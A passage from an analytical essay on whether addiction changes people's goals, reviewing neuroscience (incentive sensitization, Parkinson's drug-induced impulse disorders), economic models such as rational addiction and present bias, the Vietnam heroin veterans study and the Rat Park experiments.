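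A similar rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock was no more attractive to the stimulated rats than to the controls, so the shock seems to have been part of what drew them to the original rod. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser adds to the brain's response to anything that already matters to the animal, whether good or bad. When they paired the laser with sugar or with cocaine, rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, while control rats split their choices about evenly.

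Nguyen and Berridge think it more accurate to say that the rats wanted the rod than that they wanted the painful shocks. Some rats seemed to hold a paw back from the rod before eventually touching it.

### A new goal or a passing state

Nguyen and Berridge also put a shoebox-sized barrier across the middle of the box, between the rat and the rod. Each time a rat crossed and touched the rod, they returned the rat to the starting side. Rats in the two stimulated groups climbed over and got a shock about 12 and 10 times per session, compared with 1.4 times for the controls. The controls also climbed over nearly six times without touching the rod, so climbing alone doesn't show much. The groups differed mainly in how often they touched the rod after crossing.

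On the fourth day of the main experiment, before the barrier test, the researchers left the laser off but kept the rod electrified. The number of shocks the rats took fell almost immediately, to 22% of its earlier level in one group and under 15% in the other. When the laser came back on the fifth day, both groups took about 11 shocks. Warlow and colleagues had seen a similar drop, and their rats had begun kicking bedding at the rod.

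With the laser in use, the rats come close to passing William James's obstacle test, because they found a way over a wall to reach something they couldn't easily see. The laser came on only near the rod, so it was off while they climbed, and the attraction must have outlasted the stimulation for at least a short time. Some of what they had learnt also carried over to other places. In a different chamber, the D1 rats poked their noses into holes about 35 times a session when this could trigger a sound they had heard near the rod, and 17 times when it could trigger a sound from their home cage.

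The rats' attraction to the rod was mostly a passing state like hunger, which makes people seek food for as long as it lasts. Nobody would say that eating lunch had changed their goals. Three days of pairing can't show what months of it would do, however. The case is less like Nadia and the price of petrol. The rats' ranking might also have stayed the same, if they always preferred a rod with a laser to an empty corner, and an empty corner to a rod without one. But petrol prices are a fact about the drive, whereas the laser acts on the brain that does the ranking.

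Sensitization, by contrast, leaves a readiness to react that lasts for years, though the wanting itself still comes and goes. It is as if the man on opioids had a laser in his head that drug cues could switch on. If he rarely meets a cue, he has a weakness that he sometimes gives in to. If his phone, his kitchen and his route home are all full of cues, he will pursue the drug in most of the situations he is in, and this is hard to distinguish from having a new goal.

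Robinson and Berridge think such wanting can be compulsive, though not in Aristotle's sense, where the person does nothing, as when a wind carries them off. People can resist it many times, and they respond to threats and incentives. But someone in recovery has to resist every time, and a single failure can bring on a relapse.

### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, binge eat or pursue sex so much that it harms them. Doctors call these impulse control disorders.

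*The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, a cohort study, reports that estimates of how many patients with Parkinson's develop these behaviors range from 3.5% to 58.3%. The estimates depend largely on what researchers count and for how long.

- In a study that followed patients for five years, Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, found that about 46% developed a disorder at some point. Disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist, and higher doses carried more risk. The link with levodopa was not strong.
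- In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of the others.
- A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, reported disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without the disease.
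- About 45% of patients in a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, reported at least one such behaviour, most often binge eating. Only 4.2% reported problem gambling.

None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and patients who get agonists may differ in other ways from those who don't. But the drugs are likely a cause, given the effect of dose. Robinson and Berridge also note that unmedicated patients are less prone than other people to drug abuse and behavioural addictions.

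Some patients also take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribe and visit several neurologists to get it. They don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients. In a brain-imaging study of such patients, the amount of dopamine levodopa released correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

It isn't clear why one patient gambles and another shops. Robinson and Berridge suspect that it depends on a patient's history and which rewards they come across while on the medication. In another paper, they describe a woman with Parkinson's disease whose doctors treated her with levodopa and electrical stimulation of the brain. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time this broad excitement narrowed into a shopping addiction.

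Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually go away when patients stop taking agonists. Most of the behaviours in the European survey were also less common in people who had stopped than in those still taking the drugs. Stopping can be difficult, though, and the review *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* lists a withdrawal syndrome among the drugs' long-term harms.

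The recovery was slower than the one after the laser was switched off, but otherwise similar. It doesn't quite fit a theory in which sensitization outlasts the drug by years. Perhaps these patients do stay sensitized but have too little dopamine of their own for it to show. Or perhaps the gambling came mostly from the drug's immediate effect.

### Relief from withdrawal

Many researchers think that people with addictions mainly take drugs to stop feeling bad. The classic version of this view is opponent-process theory, in which the brain responds to the pleasure of a drug with an unpleasant reaction that restores the balance. With repeated use, this reaction gets stronger and lasts longer. Suppose the drug adds 10 points of pleasure and the reaction at first takes away 2. The user feels 8 points better than normal on the drug and 2 points worse than normal once it wears off. After a year,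 the reaction takes away 9 points, so the user feels only 1 point better than normal on the drug and 9 points worse once it wears off. The next dose still makes the user feel 10 points better, but 9 of those points are relief from feeling bad.

The neuroscientist George Koob and colleagues have linked stress chemicals in the brain to the unpleasant reaction. If they are right, a user's basic goals may not have changed much. He wanted to avoid misery before he took the drug, and the drug is now the quickest way to do it.

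Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief from distress, but doubt that this is the core of addiction. If it were, ending the distress should end the addiction, yet people often relapse months after detoxification. Cocaine can be highly addictive even though withdrawal from it is fairly mild. One study observed cocaine users for 28 days after they stopped and found no lasting disturbance of mood. Another study followed drinkers for ten years, and those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more while liking it as much as before.

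This is good evidence that people can be addicted without being in withdrawal. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that some kind of distress drives addiction, because people with long addictions usually have many reasons to be distressed. Withdrawal may also make drug cues more attractive, which would make it hard to distinguish wanting the drug from seeking relief.

Experiments with rats better separate the effects of sensitization from those of withdrawal. Rats that can take cocaine for only five minutes in every half hour take much less in total than rats with unlimited access for six hours or more, so they should suffer less withdrawal. But they later work harder for the drug, as we would expect if sensitization were the cause, since it depends on intermittent use.

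### Whether the theory fits opioids

Most of the original evidence came from studies of stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, and several researchers doubt that the theory applies to opioids. Aldo Badiani and colleagues argue that rats need dopamine to keep taking stimulants but not to keep taking opioids. David Nutt and colleagues point to brain scans of people with heroin addiction, in which a 50 mg dose of heroin produced euphoria but no detectable rise in dopamine.

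Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the people in those scans were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before. Tolerance can hide sensitization for days or weeks after someone stops. Two studies of people who weren't dependent on opioids did find a rise in dopamine, one with morphine and one with remifentanil. The change in the morphine scans was only 8–9%, but the method is so insensitive that this could reflect a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine.

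Many of the early rat studies were inconclusive because researchers destroyed only 17–70% of the animals' dopamine, and animals can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80–90%. In more recent experiments that silenced dopamine cells directly, animals were slower to start taking heroin and took less of it. Badiani and colleagues also found that people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge accept this, but reply that where people like to take a drug doesn't explain why some of them can't stop.

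There is good evidence that opioids act on the dopamine system, but whether they also sensitize it in people is much less certain. Rats and mice do show sensitization after morphine. Heroin users' brains respond more to pictures of drugs than of food, the reverse of what happens in other people, but this response could have causes other than sensitization. Experiments on intermittent use also give less clear results for opioids than for cocaine. Rats with intermittent access to fentanyl took less of it and wanted it more, but in one heroin study the intermittent group took more of the drug in total, so their stronger motivation could have come from either sensitization or withdrawal.

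If tolerance hides sensitization, the theory is also harder to test, because a negative result soon after someone stops taking opioids no longer counts against it. A fair test would be to scan former opioid users after weeks of abstinence and see whether the drug or its cues release more dopamine in them than in other people. Robinson and Berridge say such scans would help but know of no study that has tested whether opioids sensitize dopamine release in humans. Relief from withdrawal is therefore a well-established motive for the man on opioids, and sensitized wanting is a plausible additional one.

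## Explaining addiction without a change of goals

If the man on opioids takes the drug mainly for relief, he may want the same things as before his injury and have found a ruinous way of getting one of them. Some economists, psychologists and philosophers think that addiction generally does not change people's basic goals. They disagree about whether the addicted person is making a mistake.

### Stable tastes

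Stigler and Becker (1977) take the most extreme position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They think economists should explain changes in behaviour by looking for changes in prices or incomes, including hidden ones. They admit that nobody can prove the idea directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

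The hidden prices arise because people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they value. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at listening, so each hour of music gives them more enjoyment than before. They may then listen more, though their taste for enjoyment hasn't changed.

Stigler and Becker suppose that a heroin user wants euphoria and that each dose makes later doses less effective. Say a user starts with two doses a day, each giving 5 units of euphoria. A year later a dose gives only 2 units, so each unit costs two and a half times as much. If he cares a great deal about euphoria, he may cut back only from 10 units to 8, which now takes four doses, twice as many as before. If he cared less, he might settle for 2 units and take one dose. On this account, heroin is addictive because its users are insensitive to price, rather than users being insensitive to price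 because heroin is addictive.

This account explains how people can use more of a drug while enjoying it less, which Robinson and Berridge attribute to a split between wanting and liking. But it doesn't explain why the cocaine users in Fischman's experiment kept pressing a button for doses too weak to feel.

### An addiction planned in advance

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea into a full model. A person's well-being at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is current use of the drug, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock that sums up past use. Using the drug adds to the stock, and a fixed share d of the stock fades in each period:

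next S = (1 − d)S + c.

The function u never changes. The person knows how use affects the stock and how the stock affects them, and picks the plan that gives them the most well-being over the rest of their life, usually giving less weight to later well-being.

The stock of a harmful drug does two things. It makes the person worse off at any given level of use, which is a form of tolerance. It also makes another dose worth more compared with going without. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now would lead them to use more later. The second effect isn't enough to guarantee this, because a forward-looking person also sees that adding to a large stock does more harm than adding to a small one. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is

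(ρ + 2d) × u_cS > −u_SS.

Here u_cS is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of another dose, −u_SS is how quickly the harm from extra stock grows, and ρ is how heavily the person discounts the future. Suppose u_cS is 4, −u_SS is 3 and a fifth of the stock fades each year. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, the left side is (0.1 + 0.4) × 4 = 2, which is less than 3, so they are not potentially addicted. At 50% a year, the left side is 3.6, so they are potentially addicted.

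A two-year example shows how a fully informed person could choose addiction. A man's back hurts badly in the first year and has healed by the second. He cares equally about both years. The table gives his well-being in each situation.

| | Goes without | Uses opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Year one, in pain | 2 | 9 |
| Year two, if he didn't use in year one | 10 | 8 |
| Year two, if he did | 2 | 5 |

If he never uses, he gets 2 + 10 = 12. If he uses in the first year and then stops, he gets 9 + 2 = 11, and if he uses in both years, he gets 9 + 5 = 14. So he starts, knowing that he will carry on after his back has healed. Without the injury, he would have been healthy in both years, and would have got 10 + 10 = 20 by never using and only 8 + 5 = 13 by using in both.

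In the second year he is much worse off than if he had never started, and he may bitterly regret it. But stopping would take him from 5 down to 2. Becker and Murphy answer similarly when critics object that real addicts are miserable. They say that misery often leads people to drugs, and that taking the drugs away would make them more miserable still. They compare heavy smokers who claim that they want to quit but can't to single people who claim that they want to marry but can't. Both, they argue, will act once they find a way to make the long-term gain outweigh the short-term loss.

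Suppose a new tax will make using cost him 2.5 more in the second year. If the tax comes as a surprise, he carries on, because using is still worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, more than the 2 he would get by stopping. If he hears about it at the start, he never starts, because using in both years is worth only 11.5 and never using is worth 12. The announced price rise therefore changes what he does a year before it takes effect. A person who looked only at the present would compare 9 with 2 and start anyway.

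### Two steady states

Over a longer period, the plan determines how much the person uses at each level of stock. The stock stays constant when use replaces what fades, which economists call a steady state. Suppose half the stock fades each month and someone has the following plan.

| Stock now | Fades | Use adds | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
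| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 25 | 21 | 46 |

The steady states are 20 and 40, but only the one at 40 is stable. A person with a stock of 19 uses slightly too little to replace what fades, so the stock falls to zero, while a person with a stock of 21 uses slightly too much, and the stock rises to 40. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people smoke a little, or use a little cocaine, for years. Because 20 is a threshold, a divorce or job loss could also push someone from 18 to 25 and leave them addicted long after the bad period is over.

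If past use matters strongly enough, planned use jumps at the threshold instead of rising smoothly. Someone who falls just below the threshold should then stop completely and at once, which is how Becker and Murphy explain going cold turkey.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy argue that smokers look ahead, citing an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. The fall shows that many smokers care about their health, but people can respond to a frightening report without having a lifelong plan.

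The prediction about future prices is harder to meet. Economists usually tested it by checking whether people smoked more in the year before a year of heavy smoking, after controlling for price and the previous year's smoking. If so, they inferred that smokers had been planning ahead. Cigarette data generally showed this pattern, though Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more as if only the present mattered.

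Auld and Grootendorst (2004) then applied the same test to other groceries in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes. The test can mislead because consumption of most things changes slowly. If a country drinks 100 litres of milk per person one year and 96 two years later, it probably drank about 98 in between, so next year's figure helps to predict this year's even if nobody thinks ahead about milk.

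Two other tests avoid this. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi called the earlier cigarette results very fragile and looked at tax rises that American states had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Monthly cigarette consumption fell before the taxes began. In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2020), Dragone and Raggi reanalysed Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data, using next year's price in place of next year's consumption. Canadians smoked less when cigarettes were about to become more expensive, but upcoming prices had no clear effect on consumption of milk, eggs or oranges.

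The tax study is more convincing because smokers could have known about a tax that had already passed, whereas Dragone and Raggi have to assume that people roughly foresaw next year's price. In their estimates, smokers react slightly more to next year's price than to this year's, which is odd, though the margin of error is wide. Egg consumption was also nearly as persistent as cigarette consumption, so only the response to future prices distinguished cigarettes from eggs.

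Some smokers, then, do respond to a price rise before it happens, which supports the model. But this doesn't show that they are carrying out the best plan for their lives. Dragone and Raggi note that a version of the model in which people lack self-control makes much the same predictions about announced taxes, so these tests can't sharply distinguish the two versions.

### Whether the theory explains anything

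Rational addiction became a standard tool among economists. Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, considers it absurd. To decide whether to light a cigarette, a person in the model has to plan their use of cigarettes, heroin and television for the rest of their life, with precise estimates of future prices, norms and laws. Rogeberg argues that economists make such assumptions look reasonable by telling stories that illustrate weaker ones. An anecdote about a smoker who worries about his lungs supports the idea that smokers think about the future, but not that they solve a lifelong optimisation problem.

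Rogeberg also complains that the framework is too flexible to explain anything, because economists have used it to derive use that rises, falls, goes in cycles or varies chaotically. The assumption of stable tastes has led to conflicting conclusions. Stigler and Becker reasoned that a tax would have relatively little effect on users of a harmful drug, while Becker and Murphy concluded that in the long run people respond more to the price of addictive goods than to other prices. But Rogeberg goes too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable, since it would have been contradicted if smokers had ignored the announced taxes.

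Many of the theory's contributors share some of these doubts. In *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg and Røgeberg (2010) surveyed researchers who had published on the theory, and most considered the literature a success but the empirical evidence weak.

Even if the model were right about behaviour, it would not show that tastes stay the same. The function u is stable only because it includes the stock of past use. As with the price of Nadia's drives, almost any change of taste can be described in enough detail that it no longer counts as one. Dragone and Raggi, who defend the model, describe one of its main features as "the effect of past choices on current preferences".

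Becker and Murphy insist that their account differs from its rivals in more than language. In rival accounts, different personalities fight for control of a person, while in theirs a single person follows a consistent plan. But people can plan consistently and still expect their tastes to change, like the woman in Bernheim and Braghieri's model who chose a settled outlook. The tax studies are evidence that people plan, but whether their goals stay the same is a separate question.

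### Changing one's mind on the day

Several economists keep the assumption that people's goals are stable but drop the assumption that people plan consistently over time. In the most common version, people have a present bias, meaning they give extra weight to whatever happens now. The model multiplies the value of anything later by the same number β, which is below 1, whether it is a day or a month away.

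Suppose that on Monday the man thinks about Friday, his daughter's birthday. Meeting the dealer would be worth 10 to him that day, and his regret at missing the birthday would be worth −15 the day after. With β = 0.6, the meeting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −3 on Monday, so he firmly intends to go to the party. On Friday only the regret is still in the future, so the meeting is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, and he goes to the dealer.

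Ordinary impatience would not have this effect. If he instead gave each further day 60% of the weight of the day before, the meeting would still be worth 1 on Friday, and on Monday it would be worth 0.6⁴ × 1, or about 0.13. Because that value is positive, he would have planned all week to miss the party.

Strictly speaking, the present-biased man does change his ranking of the same two evenings between Monday and Friday. But the values of 10 and 15 stay the same, and so does β, which measures his present bias. The bias that makes him vulnerable to the drug was there before he took any opioids, and may have led him to put off the dentist for years.

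The case is less clear if the drug made the weakness worse. People with drug dependence discount later rewards more steeply than others, as Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) note in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They added ordinary impatience to Keramati and Gutkin's model of several levels of value, and simulated a choice between food and a drug followed by a punishment. The more heavily the simulated user discounted, the more it sought the drug, as one would expect, since the punishment came last. Impatient people may be more likely to become addicted, or addiction may make people impatient. If addiction makes a man care much less about anything more than a day away, his goals have arguably changed, even if no single outcome has become more attractive to him.

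### Hot and cold

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, attribute mistaken drug use to cues. They assume people are in one of two modes. In the cold mode, people choose what they prefer, which may be the drug, while in the hot mode they use the drug regardless of what they prefer. Past use and a way of life with many cues both make the hot mode more likely. They also assume people know this and plan around it.

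Suppose someone can spend an evening at a bar (worth 10), at home (worth 7), or in a clinic where drugs are unavailable (worth 1). Each slip subtracts 20, after counting the pleasure of the drug. The percentages are the chances of a slip.

| | Bar | Home | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 10% chance, so 8 | 2% chance, so 6.6 | 1 |
| Regular user | 50% chance, so 0 | 10% chance, so 5 | 1 |
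| Heavy user | 90% chance, so −8 | 40% chance, so −1 | 1 |

The light user goes out, the regular user stays at home and the heavy user checks into the clinic. All three value the bar, home and the clinic in the same way and dislike slips equally. They differ only in their risk of slipping.

The heavy user gives up 6 points of enjoyment to get rid of an option. Becker and Murphy's addict would never do this, because he only takes the drug when it is the best thing for him to do. Real people do it fairly often. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005), a plainer account of the model, mentions people who enter locked facilities and drinkers who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. It also cites figures for American smokers in 2000. Some 70% wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% managed more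 than three months. Becker and Murphy would answer that people try several methods before they find one that suits them. That could explain the early failures, but it less easily explains why people relapse years later, when the worst of the withdrawal is long over.

Bernheim and Rangel interpret much of the same evidence about dopamine and wanting differently from Robinson and Berridge. They think dopamine carries a rough forecast of pleasure, which drugs inflate. A user in the hot mode is a bit like Tom with his closed bridge, except that the false information is in a part of the brain that the user can't correct by thinking. The economist George Loewenstein had described people in such states as temporarily acting on different preferences. Observers would see the same behaviour whether it came from a mistake or from a temporary change in preferences. Bernheim and Rangel can call it a mistake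 because they equate what people really prefer with the experiences they enjoy. Someone who thinks people can want things for reasons other than enjoyment need not accept that.

### One day at a time

The psychologist Gene Heyman agrees that addicted people choose badly, but thinks they do so through an ordinary process rather than in a special state. He set out this view in his 2009 book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* and in an essay in the collection *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy 2015). In his account, people can compare their options for today or compare whole patterns of days. With most goods the two methods lead to similar choices, but with drugs they can lead to opposite ones.

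For example, suppose a day with the drug is worth 12 minus the number of drug days in the last ten, and a day without it is worth 9 minus that number. The drug makes today better by 3 whatever the person has done recently, so someone who decides one day at a time always takes it. After ten days of this, each day is worth 12 − 10 = 2. Someone who compares long-run patterns of use sees that, after ten sober days, each further sober day is worth 9.

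Both people want good days and know what today's options are like. The first might care about next week as much as today but fail to count what today's dose does to it. If so, his goals haven't changed, and he may stop when a new job or a child makes him think about his life as a whole. Heyman supports this with surveys in which most people who had once been addicted had stopped, often for reasons like these.

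Heyman's account explains less well why people who can see the whole pattern still use the drug. After years of addiction, most users know that it has made their lives worse. Heyman can reply that they see this when they look back over the year but lose sight of it when the drug is in front of them. He then needs something like present bias or a hot mode to explain why.

### What the drug is for

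The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has also worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, begins by asking what people get out of using a drug that does them so much harm. In her recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, and in earlier papers, she argues that no single explanation fits everyone. Cravings matter for some people, but many use drugs for a purpose that makes sense once we know about their lives.

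People most often use drugs for relief. Someone with chronic pain, grief or memories of abuse may have no better way of getting through the evening, and if they expect the future to be bleak anyway, they have little reason to protect it. Others hate themselves and use drugs partly because they want the harm, which explains why the harm doesn't deter them. Pickard also thinks that many people are in denial that the drug is causing their problems, which would make them more like Tom.

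In all these cases, the person takes the drug because of a goal or belief that need not involve drugs. Identity is different because, after ten years, a person's friends, daily routine and sense of who they are may all depend on being a user, and quitting would leave them without an identity. Nobody starts out with the goal of remaining a heroin user, so this looks like a new goal that grew out of the addiction. It might still serve an old one, if the person has always wanted to belong somewhere. We could test this by offering them another group that would take them in. If they joined it and lost interest in the drug, then they had wanted to remain a user for the company.

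Pickard's approach explains well why people with similar drug use need different kinds of help. But people can easily find a purpose for almost any behaviour after the fact, and they may invent reasons for what they do out of craving or habit. A stated purpose is more believable if it predicts behaviour, for instance if a man who says he takes drugs for pain uses less on days when his pain is under control.

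### How to recognise a new goal

These accounts make different predictions about what a user would choose in advance and what would make him stop. The last row describes someone who has come to value the drug for its own sake.

| Explanation | His choice for next month | Would he pay to put the drug out of reach? | What should make him stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned addiction | The drug | No | A higher price, or the effects of past use wearing off |
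| Present bias | No drug | Yes, if he knows his weakness | Having to decide in advance |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | No drug | Yes | Avoiding the cues |
| Choosing day by day | No drug | Perhaps | Comparing months instead of days |
| Relief | The drug, if he expects to suffer | No | Another source of relief |
| A new goal | The drug | No | A higher price |

A user who calmly and repeatedly pays to keep the drug away from himself probably hasn't adopted it as a goal. Paying is better evidence than saying that he wants to quit, because he has to give something up. But even entering a clinic doesn't always show that a user wants to quit. Bernheim and Rangel mention users who go through detoxification because a break will make the next high stronger.

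Planned addiction is the hardest kind to distinguish from a new goal, because a planned addict and someone who values the drug for itself both choose it well in advance and respond to its price. They would react differently to a hypothetical pill that removes every effect of past use. The man in the two-year example would gladly take it in the second year, because his well-being would rise from 5 to 10 and he would have no more reason to use. Someone who valued the drug for itself would refuse the pill if it threatened his interest in the drug, or would take it and then look for a dose.

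The nearest real equivalent is a long period of abstinence. If someone is free of withdrawal and pain, lives far from where they used to take the drug, and still goes to great trouble to get it, a new goal becomes the most natural explanation. Becker and Murphy could always reply that the stock of past consumption hasn't faded yet, because their model doesn't fix how fast it fades. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the lasting effects of past use separately from the behaviour those effects are supposed to explain.

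The circumstances in which the man on opioids sold his tools could help show why he did it. If he sold them during withdrawal or an hour after his dealer called, any of several mistakes would explain the sale. Most of those mistakes would not explain it if he sold them on a quiet morning when he felt well, to be sure of having money for the month ahead.

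## How surroundings start, sustain and end addiction

In September 1971, several thousand American soldiers who had used heroin in Vietnam flew home. They had stopped taking the drug for at least long enough to board the plane, and they were far from where they had learnt to use it. If heroin had become a goal in its own right for them, many could be expected to go to great trouble to find more.

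### Heroin in Vietnam

Congressmen had reported that 10–15% of servicemen in Vietnam were addicted, and President Nixon feared they would bring the problem home. His drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had every soldier's urine tested before departure. Those who tested positive had to stay two more weeks for detoxification. Jaffe also asked the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

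Hall and Weier (2016) describe the method in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. Robins’ team sampled 450 men at random from those who returned that month, and another 450 who had tested positive. The team interviewed 95% of the men 8–12 months later and got urine samples from 92%. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had used enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. In the months after their return, 10% used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again.

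The 1% is a share of all the veterans, and among those who had been addicted in Vietnam the share is about 5%. In Robins's later interviews, which Bet On It's *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said* quotes, the figure was 12% over three years. Nearly half of the formerly addicted men used heroin again, but most of them didn't become addicted again.

Almost everything about using heroin had changed when the men came home. In Vietnam it was about 90% pure, and a day's supply cost $6. Most users smoked it and only 9% injected it. At home a $20 bag was less than 10% pure, so injecting was the only efficient way to use it. The men were no longer bored, homesick soldiers in a war that was winding down, and their families strongly disapproved of heroin.

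Most veterans said they could easily get heroin where they lived. When Robins asked why they hadn't, they mainly mentioned fear of addiction, illness, arrest and what friends and family would think. Bet On It concludes that most of them no longer wanted to use, but these answers are about the consequences of using. A man who avoids heroin because he might go to prison is like Nadia, who stopped driving when petrol went up, and his ranking may be the same as it was in Saigon.

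Another of Robins's questions gives better evidence that the desire had faded. She asked formerly addicted men who had taken no narcotics for two years whether they ever felt like taking them. Only a quarter had, and only 4% reported a craving. She did not ask men who had used narcotics in those two years, a group that probably included those who wanted heroin most.

Some of the men may also have wanted intoxication all along and only changed the drug they used to get it. About one in four veterans had been heavy drinkers before the war. This fell to one in six in Vietnam, where the army let enlisted men drink only beer and many were under 21. Three years after their return, more than a third had serious alcohol problems, and the problem was worst among those who had used heroin. These men may have used heroin in Vietnam and whiskey at home because each was the cheapest way to get intoxicated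 there.

Most of the men had also used heroin less than daily and for under a year. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as civilian patients did, so the study provides little evidence about whether a long-term injector would lose interest in heroin after a change of surroundings.

### Why clinics and surveys disagree

Hall and Weier cite follow-up studies in which more than 90% of treated civilian heroin users relapsed within a year. Many had gone to the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, and then returned home. According to 1943 figures in *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder*, 13% of voluntary patients, 27% of those on probation and 31% of those on parole were abstinent six months after leaving Lexington. The threat of prison may have helped those on probation and parole, but voluntary patients may also have done worse because most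 left before finishing treatment.

Surveys of the general population give far more hopeful results. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimates from a large American household survey that 84% of people dependent on nicotine eventually stop being dependent, as do 91% of those dependent on alcohol, 97% on cannabis and 99% on cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered after about five years, compared with 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Heyman and others who treat addiction as a kind of choice rely heavily on figures like these.

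Both sets of figures can be right, because clinics and surveys reach different people. Suppose ten people in a town become addicted every year. Nine recover after two years and one after twenty. At any given time the town has 9 × 2 = 18 short-term users and 1 × 20 = 20 long-term ones. A survey of everyone's past will show that 90% of addictions ended within two years. In a clinic that treats a random selection of current users, more than half of the patients will have the twenty-year kind. In practice the gap is wider, since people with short addictions often recover before they look for treatment.

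Surveys also miss people who have died. *33 Year Follow up of Narcotics Addicts* traced 581 men whom California had committed to treatment in 1962–64, at an average age of 25. By 1996–97, 284 of them were dead. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that 56% of the men still living gave urine samples negative for opioids. A household survey that year could have counted many of the survivors as recovered while leaving out everyone who had died. People can also meet a survey's definition of remission while still using the drug occasionally.

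Even among patients, relapse within a year doesn't mean lifelong addiction. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* is an Australian study of people with heroin dependence. At the start, 98.7% had used heroin in the past month, compared with 24.4% 18–20 years later. Nearly all of the decline came in the first eleven years.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to new circumstances. People who find a job or a partner use less, but using less also makes both easier to find. To separate these effects, researchers have changed the surroundings of rats.

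### Rat Park

In the late 1970s the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues built an 8.8-square-metre plywood enclosure where rats lived together among cedar shavings and boxes. They compared these rats with others living alone in small wire cages, and gave both groups a choice of plain water or morphine solution. The experiments became famous as Rat Park. In the popular version, rats that were addicted in a cage gave up morphine once they moved to the park.

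The researchers never tested that. Gage and Sumnall's *Rat Park* describes the three experiments. In the first, each rat stayed in the same housing, either a cage or the colony, from weaning. For 57 days the rats had almost nothing to drink but morphine solution, and the colony rats drank more of it than the caged ones. Later, on occasional days when the rats could choose freely, the caged rats chose more and more morphine and the colony rats less and less. However, four of the 32 rats died during the study, and a group of two caged females drank the most morphine.

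The third experiment, *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine* (Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues, 1981), came closest to testing a change of surroundings. The researchers raised 16 rats alone and 16 in the colony. At 65 days old, half of each group swapped places. Two weeks later, the researchers began offering the rats sweetened morphine of various strengths. At one strength, the males drank these average daily amounts, in milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight.

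| | Living in the colony | Living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in the colony | 2.4 | 58.5 |
| Raised alone | 14.7 | 41.1 |

Where the rats lived during the test mattered much more than where they had grown up. But there were only four rats in each experimental group, the results for females were weaker, and the colony rats were drinking more by the end of each five-day test. None of the rats had tasted morphine before they moved, so the experiment addresses what starts drug use, not what ends it.

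Alexander and colleagues suspected that colony rats avoided morphine because it interfered with mating, fighting and building nests. They were less sure that morphine comforted isolated rats. Those that aren't dependent usually refuse opiates unless the solution is sweet, which would be odd if the drug eased the distress of isolation.

Gage and Sumnall's main criticism is that the researchers measured drinking differently in the cages and the colony. They weighed the cage bottles and roughly corrected for leaks, while in the colony a machine counted drops and a camera recorded which rat was drinking. If the cage bottles leaked more than the researchers allowed for, caged rats would seem to drink more than they did. Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, repeated the second experiment twice with better-matched measurements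 and did not find that caged rats drank more. His colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's had, but his caged rats drank much less than Alexander's. Petrie thought the supplier might have accidentally changed the strain of rat.

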